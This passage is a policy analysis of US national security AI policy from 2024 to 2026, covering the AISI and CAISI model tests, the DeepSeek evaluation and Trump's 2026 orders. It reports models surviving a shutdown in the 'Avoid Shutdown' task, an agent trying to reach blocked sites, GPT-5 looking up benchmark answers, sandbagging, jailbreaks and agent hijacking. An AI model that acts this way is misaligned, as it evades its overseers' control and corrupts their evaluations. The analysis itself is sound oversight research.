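Former White House officials also had doubts about internal oversight. Brianna Rosen warned against letting intelligence agencies run the waiver process and evaluate their own work. Ashley Deeks, a law professor, called national security AI a "double black box" because it involves using opaque algorithms in secret operations. Deeks proposed that several agencies jointly review high-impact operations and that this review be waived only in exceptional cases.

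The critics mainly worried that officials would abuse people's rights, but their objection also applies to the watchlist agent. An outside reviewer with access to the original records would have no reason to protect the program and might ask questions its managers had not considered. Secrecy would make such a review harder to arrange, but the government already gives some outsiders access to classified programs.

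The administration argued that clear rules would lead agencies to use AI more. An official on the White House press call described a "paradoxical" result: agencies experimented less when they did not know what the law and policy allowed. If that is right, a short list of bans could speed up adoption by making other uses seem safer. When a reporter raised the high error rates of commercial AI, another official said that agencies already had to approve systems for particular missions and the administration wanted pilot projects to reveal problems.

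The official also said that the framework would need continuous updating, and Sullivan promised regular revisions because new capabilities and legal questions might emerge. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist and former White House official, considered this flexibility an advantage. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute wanted officials to use that flexibility to keep the restrictions from becoming too tight, since China would not observe them.

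The case for flexible rules is fairly strong for AI agents, which were changing quickly in 2024. The National Security Council's deputies could have added a test for deception once the evidence justified it. But they had no deadline for considering one, and they could also have removed safeguards through the same process.

Patel warned that a new administration might not keep the documents. Trump replaced them in June 2026 with NSPM-11, which "provides no such framework", according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, a statement by the privacy group EPIC.

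## The first tests and the misuse guidance, November 2024 to January 2025

Between the signing of NSM-25 and Biden's departure on 20 January 2025, AISI published test results for two new models, formed a taskforce with other agencies, and issued draft guidance on misuse. It ran the tests jointly with its British counterpart.

The first test preceded the memorandum. The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the company released it on 22 October 2024, two days before Biden signed. The subjects AISI chose therefore show what it thought worth testing before it had formal orders. OpenAI released the second model tested, o1, on 5 December.

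### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In their November report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covered Sonnet's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, as well as the safeguards that should make it refuse harmful requests. In December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported on o1's abilities in the same three fields but did not test its safeguards. Neither report has a separate set of tests for chemistry. The institutes compared both models with the June version of Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, an earlier o1 release. They also compared o1 with the upgraded Sonnet.

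In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent. Software sent it a description of the task, a list of tools, and a record of the steps so far. The model replied with a proposed action, such as a command to run. The software carried out the action in a sandbox, a virtual environment that limits what the model can affect, and added the result to the record. This repeated until the model finished the task or ran out of steps.

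Both institutes tested hacking with "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. AISI used Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from public competitions. The British institute used 47 challenges, most of them unpublished, and had experts rate the skill each required. The levels included "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer who knows little about security, and "apprentice", someone who has worked in security for one to three years. A model got credit for a challenge if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

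For AI development, AISI used nine tasks from MLAgentBench, in which an agent tries to improve a machine-learning program. One task was to train a program to recognize marine animals in underwater photographs. A score of 0% meant no improvement over a simple starting program, and 100% meant matching the best human result. The British institute used its own mix of tasks, including repairing servers, debugging a faulty training run and answering questions that required research.

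The table gives the main scores, with the best comparison model's score in parentheses.

| Test | Measure | Upgraded Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (AISI) | Challenges solved | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Hacking, non-expert level (British) | Challenges solved | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| Hacking, apprentice level (British) | Challenges solved | 36% (29%) | 36% or 46% (46%) |
| MLAgentBench (AISI) | Average progress toward the best human result | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
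| Software engineering (British) | Average success rate | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| Machine learning (British) | Average success rate | 5% (0%) | 2% (2%) |
| General reasoning (British) | Average success rate | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

The institutes gave o1's apprentice-level score as 46% in their summary but 36% in the detailed results. The two columns are also not strictly comparable, because the institutes changed some tasks and limits between the tests. The upgraded Sonnet averaged 57% on MLAgentBench in the first report and 49% in the second. Many of the differences between models were smaller than the margin of error.

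No model in either test solved any of the 16 Cybench hacking challenges that had taken the first human team more than 75 minutes.

AISI tested the models' biology skills with practical research questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark. With software tools, the upgraded Sonnet did slightly better than human experts at interpreting DNA and protein sequences. It matched them at reading tables and did worse in the other three categories. In single attempts, o1 matched the experts only at reading tables. When it had software tools and AISI counted its most frequent answer over 20 trials, it also matched them at planning gene-cloning procedures. o1 and most of the other models did worse when AISI made some of the multiple-choice questions open-ended, so eliminating wrong options had probably helped them. The British institute did not publish its biology results.

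Sonnet's safeguards did badly. When AISI combined harmful requests with publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), Sonnet complied with most of the requests. The British institute found that a simple template raised Sonnet's rate of compliance with harmful agent tasks from 13% to 84%.

The institutes warned against treating any of these results as evidence that a model was "safe or appropriate for release". They had access for a limited time, and they expected users to find better ways of getting results from the models. The early version of o1 lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public version, and it had trouble using tools and formatting its output, which may have lowered its scores. Developers have since released far more capable models, so the scores are now mainly a record of what AI could do in late 2024.

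### Ability and tendency

The tests of software and AI development are the nearest match for "system autonomy", a risk that NSM-25 directed AISI to assess but did not define. US AISI and UK AISI gave two main reasons for running them. First, AI tools were already helping developers build new AI, which sped up progress and made it harder for safety researchers to keep up. Second, a general model might help someone build a specialized hacking model, even if the general model was bad at hacking. The second reason closely resembles the memorandum's concern about models that develop other dangerous models.

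These tests measured only what the models could do. The testers gave each model a task and scored how well it did. They did not test what a model would do if its instructions conflicted with its own continued operation.

One British task in the o1 test, "Avoid Shutdown", might seem to be an exception, but the British institute classified it as software engineering. The agent had to make sure that a program would write a particular value to a file after the testers had shut the agent down. An opposing program could interfere, for example by terminating any processes the agent had started. In one version, the agent could not see the opposing program's code. The institute adapted the task from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

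The institute gave each model ten attempts at each of the task's 28 variants. The upgraded Sonnet succeeded in 21% of its attempts and o1 in 11%. Sonnet succeeded at least once on 71% of the variants, and o1 on 57%.

An AI system would need this kind of skill to escape its operators. But the models were told to try to outlast the shutdown, so the scores don't show whether they would do so unasked. The same skill would help a hacker make malicious software that survives a cleanup.

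Testing for the tendency would require a different setup. Testers could give the model an ordinary job, such as repairing a server, and let it come across a message that an administrator will shut it down before it finishes. They would give no instructions about the shutdown and count how often the model tried to prevent it. A model that did well on "Avoid Shutdown" might never try, while a less capable model might try often and fail.

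Tests of ability can also produce hints about tendencies if testers look for them. During the hacking tests on Sonnet, the British institute noticed that the agent sometimes tried to visit blocked websites. It listed this as a limitation of the agent, along with a fault in one of the tools. The attempts may not have reflected a tendency to break rules, since the agent may have had no indication that the sites were off limits. A tester interested in loss of control would have wanted to check whether it had any.

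The tests of Sonnet's safeguards did measure conduct, because they recorded whether the model refused. But a jailbroken model breaks its developer's rules because a user has pushed it to, so these tests also addressed misuse.

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), its safety report on the model, describes the company's own research on monitoring o1's chain of thought, the reasoning it generates before it answers, for signs of deception. The report does not include the institutes' tests. The deception research is closer to a test of the model's tendencies than anything in the institutes' three fields, but it depended on OpenAI's own interest in the question.

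### The TRAINS taskforce

On 20 November 2024, AISI announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it would chair. NIST presented the taskforce as a way of carrying out the memorandum's instructions for agencies to work together. The other founding members were:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the department's Chief Digital and AI Office;
- the National Institutes of Health;
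- the Energy Department, along with ten national laboratories;
- Homeland Security and its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

The members were to develop new tests and benchmarks, assess national security risks together, and run joint red-teaming exercises. NIST wrote that this work would help "prevent adversaries from misusing American innovation". The members' expertise matched the risk areas NIST listed, from nuclear security to conventional military capabilities, but AISI still had no obvious partner for studying systems that evade their operators.

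The o1 test suggests what the other agencies could contribute. Hacking experts from CISA and the NSA read records of the models' attempts at Cybench and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were and what the models might be able to do in real operations. An official cannot learn much about the danger to a power company from a score of 45%, and few people outside those agencies are well placed to connect the two.

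TRAINS outlasted the administration that created it. By May 2026, it had participants from more than ten agencies, and CAISI (formerly AISI) chaired it.

### The guidance on misuse

AISI's other main product was guidance for developers. NIST (2025) released the second draft on 15 January, five days before Biden left office, and invited comments until 15 March. US AISI's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) cites Executive Order 14110 and the section of NSM-25 that ordered AISI to write such guidance.

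AISI defined misuse risk as the risk "that an AI model will be deliberately misused to cause harm". The size of a risk depends on how probable the harm is and how bad it would be. AISI was concerned only with the risk that a model adds to what criminals can already do with existing tools. It set developers seven objectives:

1. Identify potential misuse risks.
2. Plan how to manage them.
3. Protect the model from unauthorized access, if necessary.
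4. Measure the risks of deploying it.
5. Reduce those risks before deployment.
6. Monitor and respond to misuse.
7. Disclose how the organization manages the risks.

The first objective shows how much the method depends on a human wrongdoer. Before training a model, the developer writes "threat profiles" that identify who might misuse the model, the steps that person would have to take, how the model could help with each step, and the harm that would follow. This format works for a bioterrorist but not for the network agent that puts off security updates and falsifies its records, because there would be no person to identify.

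AISI stated in a footnote that the guidance does not cover "risks from accidental AI harms to public safety". It did not say whether misalignment counts as accidental, but the definition of misuse risk excludes misalignment either way. An appendix on chemical and biological risks makes a small exception for accidents, suggesting that organizations might also consider unintentional harm from researchers who lack safety expertise.

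The guidance does mention the evasion of human control, because AISI borrowed the definition of a dual-use foundation model from the executive order. Oddly, a model could come under the guidance because it is good at deceiving its overseers, but the developer would have to consider only how malicious people might use it.

The draft also discusses autonomy, but mostly as a feature of a criminal's tools. In an appendix on measurement, AISI distinguished tests in which a person works with an AI system from tests in which the system completes the task alone. It noted that most misuse involves "an instruction and/or other aid from a malicious actor". In the appendix on hacking, AISI warned that agents might automate whole attacks with little human oversight, and noted that worms, programs that spread by themselves, caused several of the costliest cyberattacks in history. AISI used this example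 to show how much damage an attacker could do, though a worm can also get out of its maker's control.

Some of the recommended precautions would help against loss of control anyway. AISI advised developers to test models during training as well as before release, which could reveal a problem while the model is still inside the company. Security that stops a thief from copying a model's weights could also stop the model from sending them elsewhere. AISI also suggested delaying a model's development if no safeguard was good enough. However, a developer following the draft would apply these measures in proportion to the risk of misuse, so a company that trusted its staff and expected little interest from criminals might reasonably decide it did not need them.

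### The case for starting with misuse

The draft's appendices help explain why a new institute would begin with misuse, although AISI did not cite them as the reason for the guidance's scope. Misuse has clearer threat models. Security experts have spent decades classifying hackers by skill and motive and describing the stages of an attack, so a tester can take one stage, such as finding a flaw in a program, and measure whether a model makes it easier. Biologists also have procedures for reviewing research that could help make weapons.

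In the appendix on hacking, AISI also suggested comparing the results with the harm that a type of attack already causes, by estimating how much a model would add to it. Suppose a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time. Each operation then takes 80% as long, so the attacker can carry out 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If everything else stays the same, the model increases the harm by a quarter. AISI warned that the real effect could be smaller, because the remaining targets are harder to attack, or larger, because cheaper attacks attract more criminals.

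This calculation would not work for loss of control, because escaped AI systems had no yearly toll to multiply. For rare disasters, AISI suggested multiplying the impact by the increase in likelihood, using estimates from experts or past cases. Loss of control had no past cases, so the estimate would have relied on expert opinion, as Gladstone's survey did.

The government also already employed people who knew about misuse. AISI wrote in the draft that federal agencies had sensitive information about hostile groups, past incidents and emerging threats, which developers could not easily get. An institute with few staff could use that knowledge at once. The leading experts on misalignment, however, mostly worked at AI companies, universities and nonprofits, and they disagreed about how to test for it.

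Tests of ability can also give some reassurance about loss of control. AISI noted that failure at an easy task is evidence that a model will fail at a harder one. By the same logic, a model that cannot keep a simple program running after a shutdown is unlikely to evade a company's engineers for long. This argument was fairly good when models failed hacking challenges that took people more than 75 minutes.

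The argument gets weaker as models improve. Once two models both have the skills to evade their operators, testers cannot tell from their scores which of them would do it. Testers would then need evidence about tendencies, and they would be starting late if they had measured only skill. Sonnet's results on "Avoid Shutdown" suggest that this was not a remote concern even in 2024, although getting past one opposing program is much easier than escaping from a real company.

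Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, could also undermine the tests of ability. AISI advised developers to get the best performance out of a model by adjusting its prompts and tools or training it further. That helps when a model does badly because of a technical fault, as o1 sometimes did, but adjusting prompts may make no difference if the model is sandbagging. Further training might expose sandbagging, but AISI recommended it to match what a determined attacker could do.

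Tests of what a model tends to do also have serious problems. A model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested, bad behavior in a contrived situation may never occur in ordinary use, and it is hard to know which situations to try. These are good reasons not to make a company's right to release a model depend on such a test, but weaker reasons for AISI not to try one, since it was already publishing hacking and biology results that it called preliminary. For future work on software and AI development, the institutes suggested more realistic tasks and better comparisons with human performance, but did not propose testing what a model would do unasked.

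## The revoked executive order and the renamed institute, 2025

On 20 January 2025, Trump signed *Executive Order 14148*, which revoked Executive Order 14110 and dozens of other Biden-era documents, but not NSM-25. The memorandum therefore remained in force until June 2026, even though it took its definitions from a revoked order.

### Two reviews that left the memorandum standing

In the same order, Trump told the national security adviser to review all of Biden's memoranda for "harm to national security, domestic resilience, and American values". The adviser had 45 days, until 6 March, to recommend which ones to rescind.

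Three days later, in *Executive Order 14179* (2025), Trump ordered a second review, covering everything the government had done under Executive Order 14110. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that stood in the way of "America's global AI dominance". NSM-25 arguably came under both reviews, because Biden had issued it to carry out an instruction in the revoked order.

On 14 March, Trump revoked 18 more documents in *Executive Order 14236* (2025). They included two national security memoranda, one on the foreign policy workforce and one on arms sales, but again not NSM-25. Trump did not disclose what the adviser had recommended about NSM-25. The adviser may have wanted to keep it or may not have reached a decision.

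In January, Shaw (2025) pointed out in *The National Security Memo on AI* that Trump could rescind the memorandum on his first day. Later that year, on the podcast episode *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape*, Brianna Rosen listed it among the parts of Biden's AI policy that were "so far" still in place. One plausible reason is that much of NSM-25 suited the new administration's pursuit of dominance, since it directed agencies to adopt AI faster and stay ahead of China.

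The revocation still affected the memorandum. Lawyers often read a reference to a specific provision as adopting its text as it stood when the reference was made. On that reading, the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which mentions evading human control, continued to apply within NSM-25. But companies no longer had to report their red-team results, because only the order had required it. AISI's guidance on misuse could also fall under the second review, because it cited the order as part of its basis.

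### Which deadlines the government met

Readers can check two of AISI's deadlines against its published work. AISI tested Sonnet and o1 well before the deadline of 22 April 2025, although it tested Sonnet before the memorandum was issued. It published its guidance on misuse only as a draft, which arguably falls short of the order to "issue guidance".

The other tasks are harder to check. The NSA and the Energy Department were to build classified tests, and several agencies owed the president reports by 21 July 2025. Section 3.3 did not require anyone to publish the results, so officials could have met or missed those deadlines without the public finding out. It is unclear whether Trump received the first annual report from AISI, which had a new name and mission by the due date.

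### The change from AISI to CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained about censorship and regulation in the name of national security, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". AISI had no power to limit them, because its tests were voluntary and its guidance was not binding, so the complaint fits the revoked order's reporting rule better than it fits the institute.

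The table compares the new mission with the institute's tasks in section 3.3 of NSM-25.

| Subject | NSM-25, section 3.3 | CAISI's mission |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with companies | Main government contact for voluntary testing before and after release | Industry's main government contact for testing and joint research |
| Testing | Voluntary, unclassified safety tests before release | Voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations, with no mention of timing |
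| Security risks | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, system autonomy and others | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| Civil liberties | Privacy, discrimination and free expression, as appropriate | Not mentioned |
| Guidance | Managing risks to safety, security and trustworthiness | Measuring and improving security; helping industry write voluntary standards |
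| Work with other agencies | Shared test results and a joint plan for classified tests | Joint evaluation methods and assessments |
| Reports to the president | At least once a year | Not mentioned |
| Foreign AI | Not mentioned | Capabilities and adoption of foreign systems, including backdoors and foreign influence |
| Foreign regulation | Not mentioned | Guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology |

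The statement does not name system autonomy. It names the other three risks in the same words and order as NSM-25, so its list is probably the old one with the fourth item removed. The omission is therefore stronger evidence of a deliberate choice than it would be in a list written from scratch. The words "such as" still left CAISI free to test for other risks.

NSM-25 still legally required the Commerce Department to maintain the ability to assess system autonomy, because a department's press statement cannot amend a presidential memorandum. CAISI could have cited that requirement to justify such work at any time before June 2026, but in practice its staff presumably took their priorities from the secretary.

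The department did not define "demonstrable". The word could include loss of control, because the "Avoid Shutdown" test had already demonstrated one skill an escaping system would need. But an official who considered loss of control speculative could easily use the word to keep it off the agenda.

Under the clause on foreign AI, CAISI was to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that somebody can trigger later. For example, a foreign supplier might train a network agent to open an account for spies whenever a certain phrase appears in a log. The agent would be working secretly against its operators, as a misaligned agent might, but this would be misuse, because the agent would be carrying out the supplier's plan. Some methods for finding backdoors could also reveal misalignment, but the clause covers only adversaries'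 AI, so it gave CAISI no reason to look for hidden aims in an American model.

### Frontier risks and control research in the AI Action Plan

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, which Trump had ordered in January, came out on 23 July 2025. It consists largely of recommendations to agencies. Most have no deadline, and several concern severe risks.

In a section on evaluating frontier models, the White House warned that the most powerful systems might soon pose "novel national security risks". It named cyberattacks, "novel security vulnerabilities", and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. CAISI was to lead evaluations with developers and with agencies that had relevant expertise. The White House also expected American models to show what capabilities foreign adversaries would soon have. The danger is therefore mainly misuse, either by people using American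 models now or by hostile states using their own models later. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, put this section first on his list and praised it for recognizing that such risks might be near.

In the section on "interpretability, control, and robustness", the White House wrote that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output, which makes its behavior hard to predict. That makes AI difficult to use in defense and other work "where lives are at stake". The White House proposed a research program led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, with help from CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The next national plan for AI research was to prioritize the same subjects.

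Even without anyone intending harm, a model might behave unpredictably because of an ordinary fault or because it had learned an aim its developers did not want. Interpretability research could help with either. "Control" is harder to interpret, and the White House did not define it. Safety researchers often use "AI control" for methods that prevent harm even if a model is trying to get around them, such as having a second model check its actions. Engineers also use the word for keeping any machine within set limits.

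The White House also proposed a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for "transparency, effectiveness, use control, and security vulnerabilities", and the term "use control" adds to the uncertainty. In nuclear weapons work, it means measures that prevent unauthorized people from setting off a weapon. If the drafters meant it in that sense, the test for use control was about misuse.

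The White House justified the research as a way for the United States to use AI systems "to their fullest potential" in national security. Sullivan had made much the same case for safety standards in 2024. This is a good reason to study unpredictable systems, but it is chiefly about unpredictability as an obstacle to adoption and barely addresses the possibility that a model might escape from the company developing it.

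Outside groups read the section similarly. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* connected the research to the difficulty of using unpredictable systems in high-stakes security work. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* went further and called the opacity of models "a serious national security risk". Joe O'Brien of IAPS, an AI policy think tank, welcomed the program but wanted research on how multiple AI agents interact and on other problems that industry neglects. The American Enterprise Institute's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) nonetheless listed interpretability and model behavior among the plan's "high-stakes gaps". Since the plan has a section on interpretability, the complaint is probably that the government should do more.

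Other parts of the plan address accidents. The White House wanted agencies to prepare for AI failures that could disrupt critical services, and to revise their instructions for responding to cyber incidents to cover AI. It also recommended that AI in safety-critical uses have tools to detect changes in performance. These tools would be useful if an agent misread a log, but less useful if the agent falsified records and its performance looked excellent as a result.

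One recommendation could increase the risk of passive loss of control. The White House recommended that when the Defense Department successfully automated a workflow, it try to move that work to AI permanently, "as quickly as practicable", but did not suggest keeping staff who could still do the work by hand. Lacking such staff could matter a great deal for a military computer network, though it may not for expense claims.

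### The evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI published its first major evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. The main results were:

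| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and hacking | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model, V3.1 |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks |
| Agent hijacking | Agents using R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those using American frontier models to follow malicious instructions |
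| Jailbreaking | R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common technique, against 8% for American models |
| Political content | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |
| Adoption | Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025 |

The jailbreaking result is striking because R1-0528 was the most secure of the DeepSeek models. The hijacking ratio is harder to judge without the underlying rates, since an action that is 12 times as likely can still be rare. Lutnick used the results to argue that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. This political purpose helps explain why CAISI measured cost and downloads alongside security, though it doesn't invalidate the measurements.

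The result on agent hijacking is the most relevant to control. An outsider hijacks an agent by giving it instructions that divert it from its user's task, for example by hiding them in an email that the agent reads. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The users had lost control of their agents to an attacker, at least for a time. None of the main findings concerned what a model would do when nobody had asked it to cause harm.

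CAISI's later work on Chinese models had a similar focus. In 2026 NIST reported how DeepSeek V4 performed in hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Its assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, also covered safeguards against misuse and resistance to hijacking.

CAISI did find unrequested behavior while checking its own tests. It read records of models' attempts at the 40 Cybench hacking challenges and found that some models had looked up the answers online. NIST counted three such cases for GPT-5, one for OpenAI's o3, and none for the nine other models it named. In one case, GPT-5 downloaded a published solution and submitted the answer from it.

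CAISI treated these cases as a measurement problem, since a model that looks up an answer has not shown that it can hack. But the cases also resemble small-scale misalignment, because the model got the score in a way the testers did not intend. As with Sonnet's attempts to visit blocked websites, whether that is worrying depends partly on whether the testers had forbidden it.

### Lost safety work or a sharper focus

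In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw the new name as a turn from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" toward innovation, speed and competition. The Congressional Research Service later described a broader move from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks. On this view, the government was giving up the part of the institute's work most likely to address loss of control.

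MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* instead presented the change as continuing the institute's "core mission under a new name", with support from both parties. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reported that Lutnick had indicated he would not abandon safety concerns. CAISI kept its voluntary agreements and its role in testing, and it continued to address three of the four security risks named in NSM-25.

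There is also a practical case for the narrower list. A small institute cannot test for everything, and tests for hacking or weapons capabilities give results that officials can act on. Focusing on demonstrable risks makes it harder for critics to dismiss the institute's work as speculative, which may have helped it survive a change of government.

Under that approach, officials may be unable to demonstrate a risk because they have not tried to measure it. The evidence could then come too late, as NTIA had acknowledged about open models.

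The continuity view is more accurate about misuse, while Carvao's is more accurate about loss of control, though there the change mostly affected possible future tests. AISI's published tests of Sonnet and o1 had not measured what the models would do unasked, so CAISI had no established program of such tests to cancel. The public instruction most likely to lead to one disappeared in June 2025. The Action Plan then gave CAISI a part in research on control, which DARPA was to lead.

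### Congress and the ability to override AI

Congress came closer to the subject in December 2025, in the annual defense act. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), it ordered the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. Its co-chairs are the Pentagon's deputy secretary and the Joint Chiefs' vice chairman. Its job is to prepare for systems more advanced than any in existence, including artificial general intelligence. The committee must develop a strategy that includes:

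- guardrails to maintain human decision-making "to the extent practical" and prevent misuse;
- an assessment of how AI could affect commanders, including "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence" by technical or other means.

Congress required the Pentagon to study human control of highly advanced AI. It did not specify whether people might need to override a system because of an attacker, a fault or the system's own aims. The committee responsible has to study and plan, so it could comply without testing whether any system resists being overridden. A public report is due by 31 January 2027.

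Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, warned that Congress had given the committee no staff or budget of its own, and that the committee might meet only three or four times before the report. As of 30 June 2026, they had found no public sign that the Pentagon had set up the committee, though the law did not require an announcement.

The Pentagon's own priorities may also conflict with the act's more cautious provisions. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, contrasted those provisions with the January 2026 AI strategy, in which the department told staff to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

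## Rescission and replacement of the memorandum, June 2026

Trump signed two directives on AI in the first week of June 2026. Executive Order 14409, of 2 June, concerns powerful models that companies are preparing to release. NSPM-11, of 5 June, concerns the AI that national security agencies use, and it rescinded NSM-25. Together they address largely the same subjects as NSM-25's testing program and the framework, but neither requires testing for system autonomy.

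### A classified benchmark for hacking

In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, an Arms Control Association article, Klare (2026) links the order partly to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was very good at finding software flaws. Anthropic and the administration first tried to restrict access to it, but experts soon realized that other companies, some of them Chinese, had similar models or would before long. Much of the order is therefore about repairing American networks before attackers can exploit them.

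Section 3 deals with the models themselves. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's official text, Trump gave the Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA until 1 August to set up a process that works as follows:

1. The government measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" with a classified benchmark. If the model reaches a certain threshold, the NSA's director designates it a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials.
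2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. A power company, for example, might use early access to find weaknesses in its own systems.

Developers can decline to take part, and the order states that section 3 does not authorize a licensing system. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company could offer much less. Michelle Nie of CNAS noted that a scrapped draft had allowed 90 days, which some in the industry considered too long. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, reportedly got that draft withdrawn at the last moment.

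Companies cannot opt out of the designation itself (Breaking Defense, 2026), and the NSA may or may not tell them how it rated their models. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute complained that developers cannot see the benchmark or contest the result. In practice, though, the NSA would need a company's help to test a model that only the company could use.

The order requires the lead agencies to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, but does not mention CAISI, which had been the government's main contact for testing under NSM-25. Daniel Remler of CNAS could not see why CAISI, given its experience, was not at least a joint leader, and he worried about how allies would view a process run by an intelligence agency. CAISI may still do some of the work. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that the new assessments could build on the evaluations CAISI carries out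 under voluntary agreements with major developers.

A model would probably need hacking skills to escape from a well-defended company, so the benchmark could identify some models that are capable of it. It would not measure a model's tendency to try. James Sanders of CNAS pointed out that the access provision covers only models a company plans to release. Companies also use models internally, including for research, and Sanders thought the order might encourage them to keep more models in-house. Excluding internal models is a serious gap for loss of control because an escape could begin inside the company.

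The order's section on crime is written for human offenders. The attorney general must prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI, including AI agents, to break into a computer. An agent that broke in on its own initiative would not fit that description. The defensive measures depend less on who the attacker is, since a repaired flaw keeps out an escaped agent as well as a criminal.

Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS thought a voluntary process could work for a while but called it "untenable" to leave national security to the goodwill of a few companies. The government can, however, pressure companies. The Congressional Research Service mentioned that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Knowing this may make companies more willing to accept 30 days of voluntary access.

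### The unpublished threshold

The order does not define a covered frontier model, and the Congressional Research Service expected a definition by 1 August. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the voluntary testing program was final and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official did not describe the program's contents. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose who had seen the document or when companies would start using it.

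CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the document was still secret on 10 September. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had sued on 1 September for records about the program, its legal basis and the participating companies, according to the group's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month. Around the end of October, however, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The administration may well have met its deadline, but it had not published a definition.

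Some secrecy is reasonable, because a model that has seen a benchmark's questions can score well without having the skill it tests. But Sanders observed that, even for cyber risks, evaluators routinely publish their methods and results while keeping the questions secret. The public also cannot tell whether the threshold will rise so that it covers only the most advanced models, or stay fixed and cover a growing share of models.

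Officials could have added tests for deception or self-copying to the program without anyone outside finding out. The order does not instruct them to do so, and the only benchmark it requires is for cyber capabilities.

### What replaced NSM-25

NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance immediately, but most of the replacement rules did not exist yet. Officials had until 3 September 2026 to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems, a classified annex, and an update of Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. Standard testing methods and a joint strategy on AI risk were due on 3 October. For about three months, agencies therefore had no presidential rules to replace the framework's rules on high-impact AI.

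This table compares the public texts. The column for 2024 includes the framework.

| Subject | NSM-25 and the framework (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Named risks | Misuse, accidents, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, system autonomy, and nine risks of agencies' own AI | No general list; dependence on single vendors, interference by suppliers or adversaries, theft of AI technology, and threats from foreign AI |
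| Bans | Nine prohibited uses | Censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias, and unauthorized or unlawful surveillance |
| Testing | Voluntary tests of companies' models by AISI and others; agencies test AI they plan to use | Tests of AI that agencies adopt, with standard methods from the Pentagon, NSA and intelligence director, and a new test range |
| Human oversight | Appropriate oversight of high-impact uses; a human in the loop for nuclear decisions | Commanders and agency heads remain accountable; AI must be "controllable" |
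| Civil liberties | Detailed safeguards, with reports by civil liberties officials | Use must be consistent with the Constitution and with laws protecting "American citizens" |
| Suppliers | Easier purchasing from many companies; agencies share warnings about contractors' AI | Many vendors; suppliers must not be able to disable systems or secretly change them; contracts end after repeated violations |

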